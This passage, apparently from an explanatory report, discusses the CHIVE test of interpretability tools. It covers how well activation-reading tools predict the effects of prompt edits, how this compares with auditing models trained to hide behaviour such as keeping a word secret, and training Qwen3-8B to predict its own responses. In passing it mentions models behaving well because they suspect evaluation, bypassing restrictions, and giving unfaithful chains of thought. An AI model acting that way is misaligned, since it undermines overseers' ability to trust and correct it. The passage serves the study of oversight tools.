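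### How far the CHIVE result reaches

Karvonen and colleagues point out that their test is only a substitute for real use, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit and see the result without a tool to predict it. Anthropic uses such tools mainly where no clean edit exists, for instance to judge whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being evaluated.

In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) add that most of the behaviours CHIVE finds are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour may have better-defined representations. They still consider the failure on simple behaviour "not an encouraging sign" for behaviour that is harder to check. They note that people often use the tools to find out what a model believed, and a tool might do that well without identifying causes. But such findings often imply a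 causal claim. For example, learning that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the restriction without that belief.

Some researchers value the tools for suggesting causes that nobody had thought of, which CHIVE doesn't measure. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had done this. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This suggests that the tool's ideas were not hard to think of, but there were only four cases, and Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions.

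The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. The study therefore doesn't cover methods that intervene on a network. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do under this restriction. The study also didn't test gradient methods, which were the most useful tools in *Pando*. Sparse autoencoders failed to help in both studies.

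Results from other planted tests did not carry over to CHIVE. Similar activation-reading tools had helped auditors find behaviour that researchers trained into a model, such as keeping a word secret. An auditor can often find the word by looking for an active concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. This strategy doesn't work in CHIVE, where the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. The tasks also differ, since the auditors were looking for a hidden behaviour, while CHIVE tests predictions about the effect of an edit. A cleaner comparison would use the same prediction task for models with planted behaviour and models with natural behaviour.

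Training experiments suggest that learning from natural behaviour may carry over better than learning from planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method meant to make chains of thought more faithful. It gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on a broader set of questions. In their own experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits found by CHIVE would change its responses, then asked it whether removing a planted hint would change its answer.

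Before training, the model nearly always said yes. Afterwards, when the hint was a user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the hint mattered and 9% of those where it didn't. For hints in exam questions, the rates were 83% and 53%, so it still often said yes when the hint didn't matter. A second model, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted how edits would affect Qwen3-8B's responses as well as Qwen3-8B did, so the improvement probably came from learning how the model behaves rather than from access to its own internal state. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to produce training data from a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.
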